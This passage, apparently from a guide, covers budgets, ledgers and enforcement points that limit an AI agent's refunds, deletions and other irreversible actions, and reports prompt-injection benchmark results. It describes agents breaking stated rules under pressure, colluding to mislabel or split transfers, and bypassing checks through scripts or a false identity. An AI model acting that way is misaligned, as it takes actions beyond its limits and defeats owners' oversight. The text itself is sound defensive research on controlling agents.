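The rest of RATION's limits come from earlier runs of similar tasks. The agent may use only the tools used in those runs. RATION also sets thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs, or the highest value if there are fewer than 20 runs.

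When a call would exceed one of these thresholds, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reread the request and reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half, and if the agent proposes the same call again, the call can run. The thresholds aren't hard ceilings because a hard ceiling at the 95th percentile would interrupt about one legitimate task in 20 for each quantity.

Suppose the shop used a threshold of 20 refunds. An agent that insisted on every refund could issue 400 of them after only eight reminders, because the threshold would rise to 30, then 45, and eventually above 500. The reminders help if they change what the agent does next, but they do not set a fixed limit on the damage.

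#### Results on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. They measured how often attacks succeeded, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
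|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

DTap is the most informative of the four tests because its agent ran on GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-4.1 used in the others. The attacks in AgentDyn and AgentDojo almost never succeeded against GPT-5.4 even without a defense, so the large improvements there are weak evidence about newer models. On DTap's customer service tasks, the closest to the shop's work, the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%.

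To find out which limits mattered, Du and colleagues added them one group at a time, using AgentDyn and the telecom tasks from DTap:

| Limits in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals across calls, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
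| Also the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits on single calls accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Totals from the request helped a little on DTap and stopped more than half of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn. The thresholds from past runs made no difference to attacks on DTap. On AgentDyn they reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, a drop within the margin of error. These results depend on the order in which the groups were tested, because each group is credited only with stopping attacks that the earlier ones missed.

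RATION counts tokens and actions separately and doesn't combine them into one risk score. It counts tokens after the model responds and each tool call after it runs. The test switched on all the thresholds together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from counting actions and how much from counting tokens.

A smaller test, with no attacker, is closer to the ordinary mistakes that worry the shop. In 12 web tasks, the page the agent needed was missing, and in 18 others the website refused further requests because it had received too many. Without a defense, the agent did something unsafe in ten of the 12 runs with a missing page, mostly by probing parts of the site that the user hadn't asked about, and in two of the other 18. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in either group.

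Replacing the 95th percentile with the 80th, or with the highest past value, changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. The source of the records mattered more. When the researchers used runs of invented requests instead of past ones, attacks on ASB still failed, but the agent completed only 48.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 80.0%. A business with no records may therefore do better to start with generous thresholds and tighten them as it collects real runs.

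### Removing the permission instead

Some security designs take the dangerous tool away from the agent, so the owner doesn't need to choose a numerical limit, keep a ledger or estimate the loss from misuse.

Malhotra objects that an agent without permission to delete will eventually have a good reason to delete something. A person then has to run the command for it, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. With a refilling limit, the agent can do routine deletions itself and has to ask only when it needs to delete more than usual.

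Du and colleagues also tested Tool Filter, a defense that reads the user's request and chooses a fixed set of tools before the agent starts. It was better than RATION at stopping attacks on DTap, where 11.2% succeeded. But the agent completed 29.0% of ordinary DTap tasks, compared with 80.7% without a defense, and none on AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks depend on information the agent discovers along the way, so the request alone is a poor basis for choosing tools.

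Removing tools can work when the choice reflects how people do the job. RATION's allowlist also removes tools, but it keeps every tool that similar tasks have used before. On the DTap telecom tasks, adding the allowlist cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 6.4%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 71.8% to 70.0%.

Both sides are therefore right, but about different actions. The shop loses nothing by removing the agent's permission to delete orders, because the agent doesn't need it to answer tickets. But the shop has to limit refunds instead, because issuing them is part of the agent's job.

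### The shop's limits

The shop sets its limits somewhat above an ordinary day's work:

| Action | Ordinary day | Limit | Worst loss in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20, for a total of $600 | $100 each and $1,000 a day | $800, after recovering a fifth of $1,000 |
| Emails | 100 | 150 a day | $750, if every email contains a wrong promise |
| Permanent deletion | None | Only with a second key | None from the agent acting alone |

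The software adds up refunds on the same order, so the agent can't split a large one to get around the $100 ceiling. It applies the daily limits to the past 24 hours, so the agent can't use two days' allowance around midnight.

The most the agent can refund in a day falls from $200,000 to $1,000. The ceiling on each refund would have reduced it only to $40,000, at one refund per step. Staff response time also matters much less. Before, a 30-minute delay could have cost $72,000. Now, at its full speed of one step every 10 seconds, the agent could use the whole $1,000 in 100 seconds, but the software then refuses further refunds however long the staff take to notice.

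The refund limit is also independent of the $20 token-cost budget. With a cheaper model, the agent could take more steps a day but still couldn't refund more than $1,000.

The limits will sometimes block legitimate work. A customer who deserves a $150 refund has to wait for a person. If a faulty batch of mugs leads 40 customers to ask for $30 each, the agent can refund only 33 of them that day, even if it issues no other refunds. The shop could raise the limit for a day, but someone other than the agent should make that change.

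Some mistakes also fit within the limits. An agent that refunds $1,000 every day when customers are owed only $600 would cost the shop an extra $12,000 a month before recoveries, so someone still needs to check a sample of refunds. The email limit doesn't prevent leaks, because a single message can reveal private data. Address changes have no limit yet, and a faulty change process could misdirect every parcel that ships before someone notices.

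The figures also hold only for a single agent. If the shop added a second agent with its own allowance, the two could refund $2,000 a day in total unless they shared a ledger.

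## When many agents draw on one budget

Suppose the shop divides its 100 daily tickets among ten copies of its agent to answer customers faster. Each copy keeps the original limits of $100 per refund and $1,000 a day. On an ordinary day, each copy issues about two refunds, for the same total of $600. But the most the shop could refund in a day rises from $1,000 to $10,000, and its worst loss rises from $800 to $8,000, even though every copy obeys its own limit.

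The ten copies run the same model with the same instructions, so if the shop publishes a badly worded refund policy, all ten may misread it on the same morning. Having ten copies might matter little if their mistakes were unrelated, because a single faulty copy could still refund only $1,000.

The shop could give each copy $100, a tenth of the $1,000 limit. But a copy that had refunded $30 for a mug couldn't then refund $80 for a lamp, even if the other nine had refunded nothing. Zhu and Wang point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) that fixed shares are safe but leave money unused with idle agents. The alternative is a shared ledger, a single record of charges for all ten copies.

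### The irreversibility budget

The most detailed design for a shared ledger takes its name from a proposal for military agents. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) suggested scoring every tool call from 0, for a fully reversible action such as reading a database, to 1, for a fully irreversible one such as authorizing a weapon's release. The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches the "irreversibility budget" that a commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue.

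Sahoo also proposed a collective budget for groups. In a worked example with invented figures, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 and share a collective budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the collective one can stop the group before every drone has used up its own. But no action can score above 1, so two irreversible actions can count the same even if one costs a thousand times as much.

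Mohammadi and co-author Bindschaedler kept the name and changed the unit to possible loss. They define an action's charge as a high quantile of its residual loss:

charge = the smallest amount x such that the residual loss is no more than x with probability γ

Their simulation uses γ = 0.95, which produces the 52% charge on the purchasing agents' orders. The average loss is only 25%.

A quantile can miss rare disasters. If an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would charge nothing for it. Adding quantiles can also understate the risk. Two independent actions of this kind have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so the 95th percentile of their combined loss is $10,000, but the ledger would still charge nothing.

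Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that quantiles don't add up reliably and mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as an alternative. Expected shortfall would charge $8,000 for each of the two actions.

### Charging several ledgers at once

In this design, an action counts against three budgets: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and that of the owner. The software handles each request in four steps:

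1. A pricing service outside the agent's control looks up the charge.
2. The software checks all three ledgers. On each one, it adds the new charge to the charges already reserved or committed.
3. If any of the three sums exceeds that ledger's budget, the software refuses the action and reserves nothing.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge on all three ledgers and lets the action proceed.

When an action is complete, the software moves its charge from "reserved" to "committed." If the agent cancels the action, the software releases the charge.

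Other requests must not change the ledgers between the check and the reservation. Otherwise, two copies of the shop's agent could both spend the last of the allowance. The same error let Khan's three agents overspend a shared token cap.

A lost reply causes a different error. Zhu and Wang describe two workers that are each allowed one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A requests its own but gets no reply, so the software assumes the payment failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, for a total of three payments on a budget for two.

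Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same until an answer arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the charge on the ledger until the receiving system either confirms the payment or proves it can no longer happen. If the system can do neither, the budget loses that amount permanently. In the shop, an unanswered $80 refund request would keep counting against the limit.

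A broken network connection forces a choice between safety and availability. If two groups of agents each have a copy of the ledger and can't communicate, both can spend the same remaining $100. Zhu and Wang proved that agents can safely keep spending while disconnected only if each group already has an exclusive share of the budget. They tested their protocol on small formal models and with programs they crashed on purpose, but not with live agents.

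The accounting itself is fast. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge on three ledgers held in one computer's memory. A real ledger would be slower because it must save every charge and often coordinate several machines.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates a loss of $250,000 over a trading day.

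Each run has 1,000 time steps. In calm periods, an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step. For 50 steps, an alert about rising prices increases the chance to 5%. The fleet proposes about 24 orders in the 950 calm steps and about 125 in the 50 busy ones. A typical order is worth about $15,000.

With only the individual limits, the fleet overdrew in all 300 runs, and the average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or $600,000. With a shared budget of $250,000, it overdrew in none. The simulation then changed the number of agents but not the tolerance:

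| Agents | Average loss, individual limits only | Average loss, shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The multiple rises to 48 because the fleet is 20 times larger and the tolerance is the same. The loss per agent barely changes, at about $12,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss, but the individual limits would not make the fleet's total match the amount it chose.

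The 0.48 also follows from the assumptions. At a charge of 52 cents per dollar ordered, a $250,000 ledger is full after about $480,000 of orders. The company loses a quarter of that on average, or $120,000, which is 0.48 of the $250,000. The simulation supplies the correct charges, so these runs test the accounting and not how well anyone can estimate a loss.

A simpler control is a circuit breaker, which stops every agent once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. With no delay in observing losses, the average loss was 1.03 times the tolerance, because the order that tripped the breaker had already gone through. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the whole burst of orders, the loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as having no breaker.

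The shop would have an even longer delay because it learns how much of a mistaken refund it can recover only after asking the customer to return the money. A shared ledger avoids this delay by recording an estimated loss before each action.

### The work a shared budget refuses

A budget equal to the tolerance let through every routine order before the burst but only 14% of the orders during it. Each agent had a sensible reason to buy before prices rose, so the company may have lost money by buying too little. After the burst, the agents could place hardly any orders, even routine ones, until the budget refilled.

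Raising the budget allows more orders but weakens the protection. At twice the tolerance, the fleet overdrew in 33% of runs. When the budget was halved, 93% of routine orders still went through.

Separate budgets for each workflow keep one faulty group of agents from using up the whole budget. When a faulty workflow shared a single ledger with a normal one, the normal workflow completed 48% of its work. It completed 89% when no workflow could use more than 60% of the company's budget.

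The company can also let a person approve extra actions. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 approvals per period restored 93% of the activity after a burst and raised the possible loss by $75,000. The simulation doesn't count approved losses as overdraws, so its result of no overdraws covers only losses that nobody approved.

Refilling the budget each period also gives attackers a new allowance. One attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through.

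### When the charges are wrong

If every charge is half what it should be, the fleet overdraws in 32% of runs, and the ledger would show no sign of a problem. Doubling the budget gives almost the same result, for the same reason. The ledger admits orders worth about $960,000, with an average loss of $240,000, so a loss only slightly above average exceeds $250,000.

An owner would notice charges that are too high sooner than charges that are too low, because at four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

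Mislabelled actions are a worse problem than low charges. In one test, colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, which lowered the charge for them, and the fleet overdrew its budget in 77% of runs. The design is meant to prevent this by having trusted software assign the label from the tool and the request. If the software can't identify an action, it assigns the matching class with the highest charge.

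Even correct labels don't guarantee that the fleet stays within budget when one cause ruins many recoveries at once. The 52% charge allows for bad luck on a single order, and good and bad luck usually average out across many orders. But the supplier whose price alert set off the burst might also stop accepting cancellations. In the simulation, a shared cause of this kind reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The average order then lost 75% of its value, well above the 52% charged, and the fleet overdrew in 59% of runs while the ledger stayed within its limit.

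Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a five-step delay in a 50-step burst, the fleet still overdrew in 39% of runs. With a ten-step delay, it did no better than with no adjustment.

If the ledger charges the full value of every order, losses can't exceed the budget even if recovery fails completely, and this protection needs no detection. But the agents can do less. In a test that mixed refundable and final transactions, charging by type of action let through 1.8 times as much value as charging the full amount. The shop's refund limit already counts the full amount, so if customers return nothing, the shop loses $1,000 instead of $800.

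### How alike agents act

A shared budget matters most if agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from the public benchmarks τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions. They looked at the 22% of tool calls that pay, refund, delete, update, send or create something.

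Repeated attempts at the same τ-bench task, treated as a fleet, agreed far more than independent choices would. This is weak evidence about a real fleet, because competent agents should usually do the same thing when the same customer makes the same request, whereas the shop's copies answer different customers.

AgentDojo provides a better comparison because agents working on different tasks can encounter the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84% of the agents took the same kind of action, and the lowest figure was 48%. The categories of action were broad, which may have made agreement more likely. The study also doesn't show that the agents' losses are equally hard to recover.

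Other studies measure how much agents' mistakes overlap. If each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second doesn't. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the forecasting errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The result applies to forecasts, but it suggests that ten copies of the shop's agent would often be wrong together.

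Using different models may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders were correlated across models. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The study used only seven models and simulated trading, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

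Ross and colleagues also found that agreement can be useful. Adding more trading agents kept prices closer to the true value when the agents had accurate information. But when they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. The copies in the shop similarly share a refund policy, so they all benefit or all err depending on whether it is clear.

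Agents can also influence one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs from their titles and lyrics, with or without a count of earlier recommendations. In all 13 models tested, seeing the count shifted agents' choices away from their independent preferences, though the effect was weaker in more capable models.

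This doesn't contradict the trading results, because the seven models compared never saw one another's answers. A more capable model may copy less and still arrive at the same mistake by itself. For the shop, hiding other copies' refund decisions would reduce copying but wouldn't correct a misleading policy.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, examine the same problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show that the risk from a shared shock doesn't average out, however large the fleet becomes. In their model, detecting an irreversible action afterwards can't reduce the harm. The owner has to prevent the action or divide the fleet so that fewer agents face the same shock. A shared budget is preventive because it blocks the action before any loss. It caps how much the agents can lose together but doesn't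 make a common mistake less likely.

### Splitting an action

A limit on the number of large actions, like a limit on the size of each action, can fail when an agent splits a large action into small ones. If an owner allows only two large refunds a day, an agent can move the same money through ten small refunds that don't count toward the limit. Giving each agent a separate limit makes this easier, because the agents can divide the small actions among themselves.

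In a simulated attack, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual limit. The individual limits let all of it through. The shared budget admitted only $459,000, however small the pieces were, because every piece counted toward the same total. Also limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000.

Chen proved a general version of this result. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the money already refunded, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for that exposure. The charge for an action that adds an amount d is:

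Φ(E + d) − Φ(E)

When the software adds these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the charge at the end minus the charge at the start, regardless of the number of steps in between.

Suppose the shop wants charges to rise steeply with the total and sets Φ(E) = E² / 1,000. A single $500 refund has a charge of 250. Five refunds of $100 have charges of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which also add up to 250. If the software charged each refund as though it were the first of the day, the five charges would total only 50, and the agent could reduce its charge by 80% by splitting the refund.

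Chen calls this the no-splitting property. It holds only if the actions share one total, the software updates that total before calculating the next action's charge, and the risk depends on the total rather than on the order of the actions. If five copies of the agent had separate ledgers, each could issue one $100 refund for a charge of 10, and splitting would again reduce the total charge. New sessions, related companies and other agents acting as proxies create the same loophole.

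Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, closes that loophole by adding together all activity under common control, whichever ledger it first appears in. The proof assumes that the insurer can see all of that activity and tell who controls it, which is fairly easy within one organization but much harder if an operator hides behind several companies.

Total value isn't always the best thing to limit. In Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, a payer has approved four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and one alternative recipient for each, but allows at most one substitution. The payment software can't yet verify which substitution the payer chose. Suppose it was the 12-unit payment, and an attacker controls the agent:

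- A cap on the value of substitutions must be at least 12, or the agent couldn't correct the largest payment. The attacker can send 12 units to the outdated recipient and use the cap for three wrong substitutions of 4 units each, misdirecting 24 units.
- A limit of one substitution allows only one wrong 4-unit payment in addition to the outdated one, so the attacker misdirects 16 units.

In tests on adapted payment data, the count cap reduced the worst loss by about 3% to 17% compared with the value cap. It works here because the payer fixed every payment in advance, so the agent can't split one. The shop's agent chooses its own refund amounts, so the shop still needs a limit on value.

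### The shop's shared limits

The shop puts all ten copies on one ledger and adds a smaller limit for each copy:

| Over the past 24 hours | Each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $200 | $1,000 |
| Emails | 30 | 150 |

The $100 ceiling still applies, and the software adds up refunds on the same order across all copies. Otherwise, ten copies could each refund $100 on a $1,000 order.

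Suppose ten copies of an agent share a refund limit of $1,000 a day, and each copy has its own daily limit of $200. A copy normally refunds about $60 a day, so $200 leaves room for an unusual run of tickets, and one faulty copy can use only a fifth of the shared limit. If all ten misread the refund policy, they can still refund only $1,000 in total, but they could do it in about ten seconds by issuing one $100 refund each. Customers still owed a refund that day would then have to wait for a person to handle it.

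The limit for each copy also depends on reliable identification, because a copy that could pass as another would gain a second $200.

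## Where to enforce the limit so that the agent cannot go round it

The shop's limits work only if software applies them to every call and the agent can't change or avoid that software. An enforcement point is a place where software can refuse an action before it takes effect. The shop could put its limits in the agent's prompt, the agent's own software, a proxy between the agent and outside systems, or those outside systems, which engineers call resources. The prompt is not strictly an enforcement point, because an instruction in it can't block a call if the model decides to make one.

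| Place | Information available | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The conversation, and the reasons for a rule | Any call the model makes anyway | A few tokens per step |
| The agent's own software | The tool, its arguments and the task so far | Calls made another way, such as from a script | Microseconds per call, plus some code for each tool |
| A proxy that holds the credentials | The request, the caller's identity, and totals across agents | Calls made with other credentials, and effects that the request doesn't reveal | A service to run and protect, and a short delay per call |
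| The resource itself | Every request that reaches it, and what the request would change | The purpose of the action, and activity in other systems | Little to run, but the owner may have to accept whatever limits the provider offers |

### Instructions in the prompt

Adding a 100-token rule to the prompt would cost the shop 40 cents a day, since its 400 daily steps would use 40,000 more tokens. Written rules can also cover judgments that are hard to code, such as whether a complaint justifies a refund.

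The model may not follow its instructions. Malhotra estimates that one sentence in an instruction file, such as advice to look for a shared cause of test failures, works about 80% of the time. That is an engineer's impression from one workplace, but experiments also show that models often break rules they have been given.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models on 328 risky situations. When they asked whether an action, described in general terms, was risky, every model was right more than 98% of the time. When they showed the models a record of an agent taking the action, the models recognized the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When the models were themselves the agents in these situations, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

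Every situation came from a run in which an agent had already done something risky, so these rates would be far too pessimistic for ordinary work. Language models also simulated the tools and judged the results. Still, a safety prompt helped considerably, raising GPT-4o's rate of safe behavior from 9.1% to 53.6%. The best rate for any model with such a prompt was 69.2%. Having the same model review each proposed action separately raised GPT-4o's rate to 72.3%.

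Those models are now old. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 more recent models, all with openly available weights, on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might still need a second signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the right choice was to stop and report the problem. The researchers varied where the rule appeared, and whether the software pressed the agent to finish:

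| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken, no pressure | Rule broken, under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure was an instruction to complete the task and up to six automated reminders if the agent stopped early. Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it, since 98.3% of document-rule violations under pressure came after the rule had appeared in the text the agent read. Models varied widely under pressure. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%.

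The shop should therefore state its rules in the agent's instructions rather than in a policy document that the agent has to look up. Even then, some violations would remain. If one customer a day deserves a refund above the agent's limit, and the agent breaks the rule in 4.7% of these cases, it would break the rule about 17 times a year.

Models may become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models rules about what to include in their answers and what to leave out. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. An owner who checked only for the incident number would conclude that the model was still following its instructions.

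The rules in this experiment concerned formatting, so bans on dangerous actions may hold up better. The effect also depends on the model, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Repeating the rules during the conversation restored compliance. The shop's agent takes an average of four steps per ticket, so this problem affects it less than a coding agent that works for hours.

### A check in the agent's own software

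The runtime can compare each call with the limits just before running it, and it can look up the ticket or the order. The check is fast because it doesn't need a network connection.

How easily an agent can avoid the check depends on what else it can do. The shop's agent can use only tools the shop wrote, so a check inside the refund tool covers every refund it can issue. A coding agent can usually run commands on the same machine, so it might call the payment company from a script, find the key in a settings file, or edit the check itself.

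*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues for separating the model from the software that acts. The agent runs in one process and can only propose actions. A second process, which the agent can't modify, checks each proposal and carries out those it approves. Fokou tested this boundary by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and sending harmful tool calls straight to the checker. The checker blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with its default settings and all of them with stricter ones. Fokou wrote both the attacks and the defense, so an attacker who studied the checker might do better.

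The shop's shared ledger also has to be outside the agents' own software, in a place that all ten copies use and none can edit.

### A proxy that holds the credentials

A proxy is a program that relays an agent's calls to outside systems. The agent sends each request without a credential, and the proxy checks it against the limits. If the request is within the limits, the proxy adds the credential and forwards it. Otherwise, it returns error 403 ("forbidden"). Neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's hidden instructions can change the result, because the check only compares numbers.

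At Anthropic, Malhotra's team runs a proxy beside every agent session. The proxy stamps each call with an identity it already knows, so the agent never states its own name. Otherwise, an agent that had used up the allowance for "Sachin" could call itself "Sachin two" and get another allowance.

The stamp also has to carry over to any programs the agent starts. When one of the team's agents launches a job on the Kubernetes cluster, the cluster labels the job with the agent's identity, and any child jobs inherit the label. Quotas, rate limits and alerts use the label, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by dividing its work among child jobs. The proxy can also add a session number, which helps engineers find the faulty session when several are running at once.

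A proxy can check only what the request contains. A request to delete every job that matches a filter looks much the same whether the filter matches three jobs or about 200, as in the cleanup at Anthropic. To count the jobs, the proxy would have to query the cluster first, and the number could change before the deletion.

The proxy is also one more service to run, and if it fails, the agent can't work. Anyone who breaks into it gains every credential it holds. The extra delay should matter less. If a proxy added 50 milliseconds to each of 400 calls a day, the shop's agents would wait 20 more seconds in total.

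#### A commercial example

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway that runs outside the agent's code and checks every call the agent makes through it. According to AWS, the gateway turns each call into an authorization request containing the user, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. A policy engine then allows or denies the call.

Owners write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule meant to let only a user named John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of $500 or less. But the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS also offers an automated analysis that looks for conflicting or redundant rules, but it might not catch this error, because a rule can be consistent and still differ from what its author meant.

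The shop could use a similar rule for its $100 ceiling. Its daily limit is harder to enforce, because the authorization request in AWS's example contains the current refund but no running total. The shop would have to keep a ledger elsewhere and check it before each refund.

### Quote, bind and commit

An approval can become out of date before the action runs. The software might approve a refund just before an employee issues the same one by hand. Chen's pricing scheme deals with this by splitting each action into three steps:

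1. **Quote.** The software converts the agent's request into a standard form, checks it against the current data and estimates the charge. It also determines the safe default. At this stage it changes nothing and deducts nothing.
2. **Bind.** If the charge fits in the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a token, which here means a signed permission for that one action. If the charge doesn't fit, the software uses the safe default or asks a person.
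3. **Commit.** The program that holds the credentials checks the token against the current data. If everything still matches, it runs the action.

The token includes a hash of the data that the software read for the quote. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The software recomputes the hash at the commit step. If the new hash differs, the token is no longer valid, and the software must prepare a new quote or use the safe default.

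Suppose a customer paid $100 for an order that included a $30 mug, and the mug arrived broken. The shop's agent requests a $30 refund. The software reads the order, finds no earlier refunds, deducts $30 from the budget and issues a token. Meanwhile, the customer phones the shop and an employee refunds the mug by hand. This changes the order record, so the token no longer works. The software prepares a new quote from the updated record, and a rule against refunding the same item twice can stop the request. Without the second check of the order, the customer could receive $60, and the payment company wouldn't object because the total is still below $100.

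The token also becomes invalid if it expires, if the policy changes, or if a new estimate of the charge exceeds the maximum written in the token.

The owner has to choose carefully which data to include in the hash. Here, the record for the order in question is about right. If the shop hashed the whole order table, every new order would invalidate every outstanding token, and if it hashed only the customer's name, the token would stay valid after the employee's refund. Even with the right data, an employee could still issue a refund in the instant between the final check and the payment, because the order record and the payment account are in different systems.

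In Chen's design, the model never holds the credentials, so an agent under an attacker's control can propose an action but cannot issue itself a token. The design does not cover stolen credentials or a break-in at the program that runs the actions.

### Holding back a group of actions

Some actions make sense only together. If the shop's agent emails a customer that a refund is on its way and the refund then fails, the shop can't unsend the email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats such a group of actions as a transaction, a database term for changes that should all succeed or all fail.

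Atomix is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It handles each action according to how reversible it is:

- It runs reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the transaction fails.
- It holds changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, and applies them at the end.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until everything else is ready. In the meantime, it tells the agent that the action is in the queue.

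Like Chen's token, a transaction can go out of date. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and records it when the agent reads the resource. If another transaction changes the resource first, the number no longer matches, and Atomix cancels the agent's transaction and retries it with the new data.

One test of Atomix used 500 transactions that should have failed before an irreversible message went out. Without Atomix, all 500 messages went out, and 400 went out under a common alternative that runs each action immediately and tries to reverse it later. Atomix let none through, and it delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid transactions. But when the researchers deliberately gave the messages the wrong reversibility class, Atomix let through 300 of the 500 it should have stopped. Its protection therefore depends on classifying actions correctly, which an action budget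 also requires.

Atomix took 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 microseconds without transactions. A typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds, more than 6,000 times as long as an Atomix step. The prototype ran as a single process on one machine, so a version that coordinated agents on several machines would be slower. Developers also had to write about 17 lines of code for each tool.

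Atomix doesn't check whether a transaction is valid. In another test, it completed all 22 invalid transactions until the researchers added their own check, and then it completed none. An owner could put an action budget at the same point, so that the software checks the total charge for the whole group of actions before releasing anything irreversible.

Checking calls as a group can also reveal harm that no single call shows. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is normal for an agent investigating an outage, but together they could leak the key. The Cordon system tracks which data each result came from and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole chain.

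Cordon also runs commands on a copy of the agent's files before changing the real ones, so it can count the files a command would delete. It can then refuse a cleanup that removes too many files, even if the agent has permission to delete each one. Checking only the command's text could miss how many files it would delete.

Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows that the researchers tested, while their versions of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers had built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon targets, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it would in practice. With every approval granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, a 23% increase that includes the wait for approval. Rejecting risky actions reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early.

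### Limits in the resource

The resource is the last place where software can refuse an action. A limit there can apply to every caller, including agents, employees and forgotten scripts. The resource also holds the data that an action would change, so it can count the affected objects directly. The hourly cap on deletions that Anthropic added to its cluster works this way.

#### Kubernetes disruption budgets

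Kubernetes offers another kind of limit, called a disruption budget. It protects a group of pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. An application might run on seven identical pods so that it keeps working if a few stop. The budget sets either how many pods must stay available or how many may be unavailable.

The budget works as a floor. If h pods are healthy and at least m must remain, Kubernetes lets a caller remove r pods only if:

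h − r ≥ m

A percentage can be misleading because Kubernetes rounds it up to a whole number of pods, as *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* explains. With seven pods, 50% is 3.5, which Kubernetes rounds up to four. A caller can therefore remove three pods if the rule is that 50% must stay available, but four if the rule is that 50% may be unavailable.

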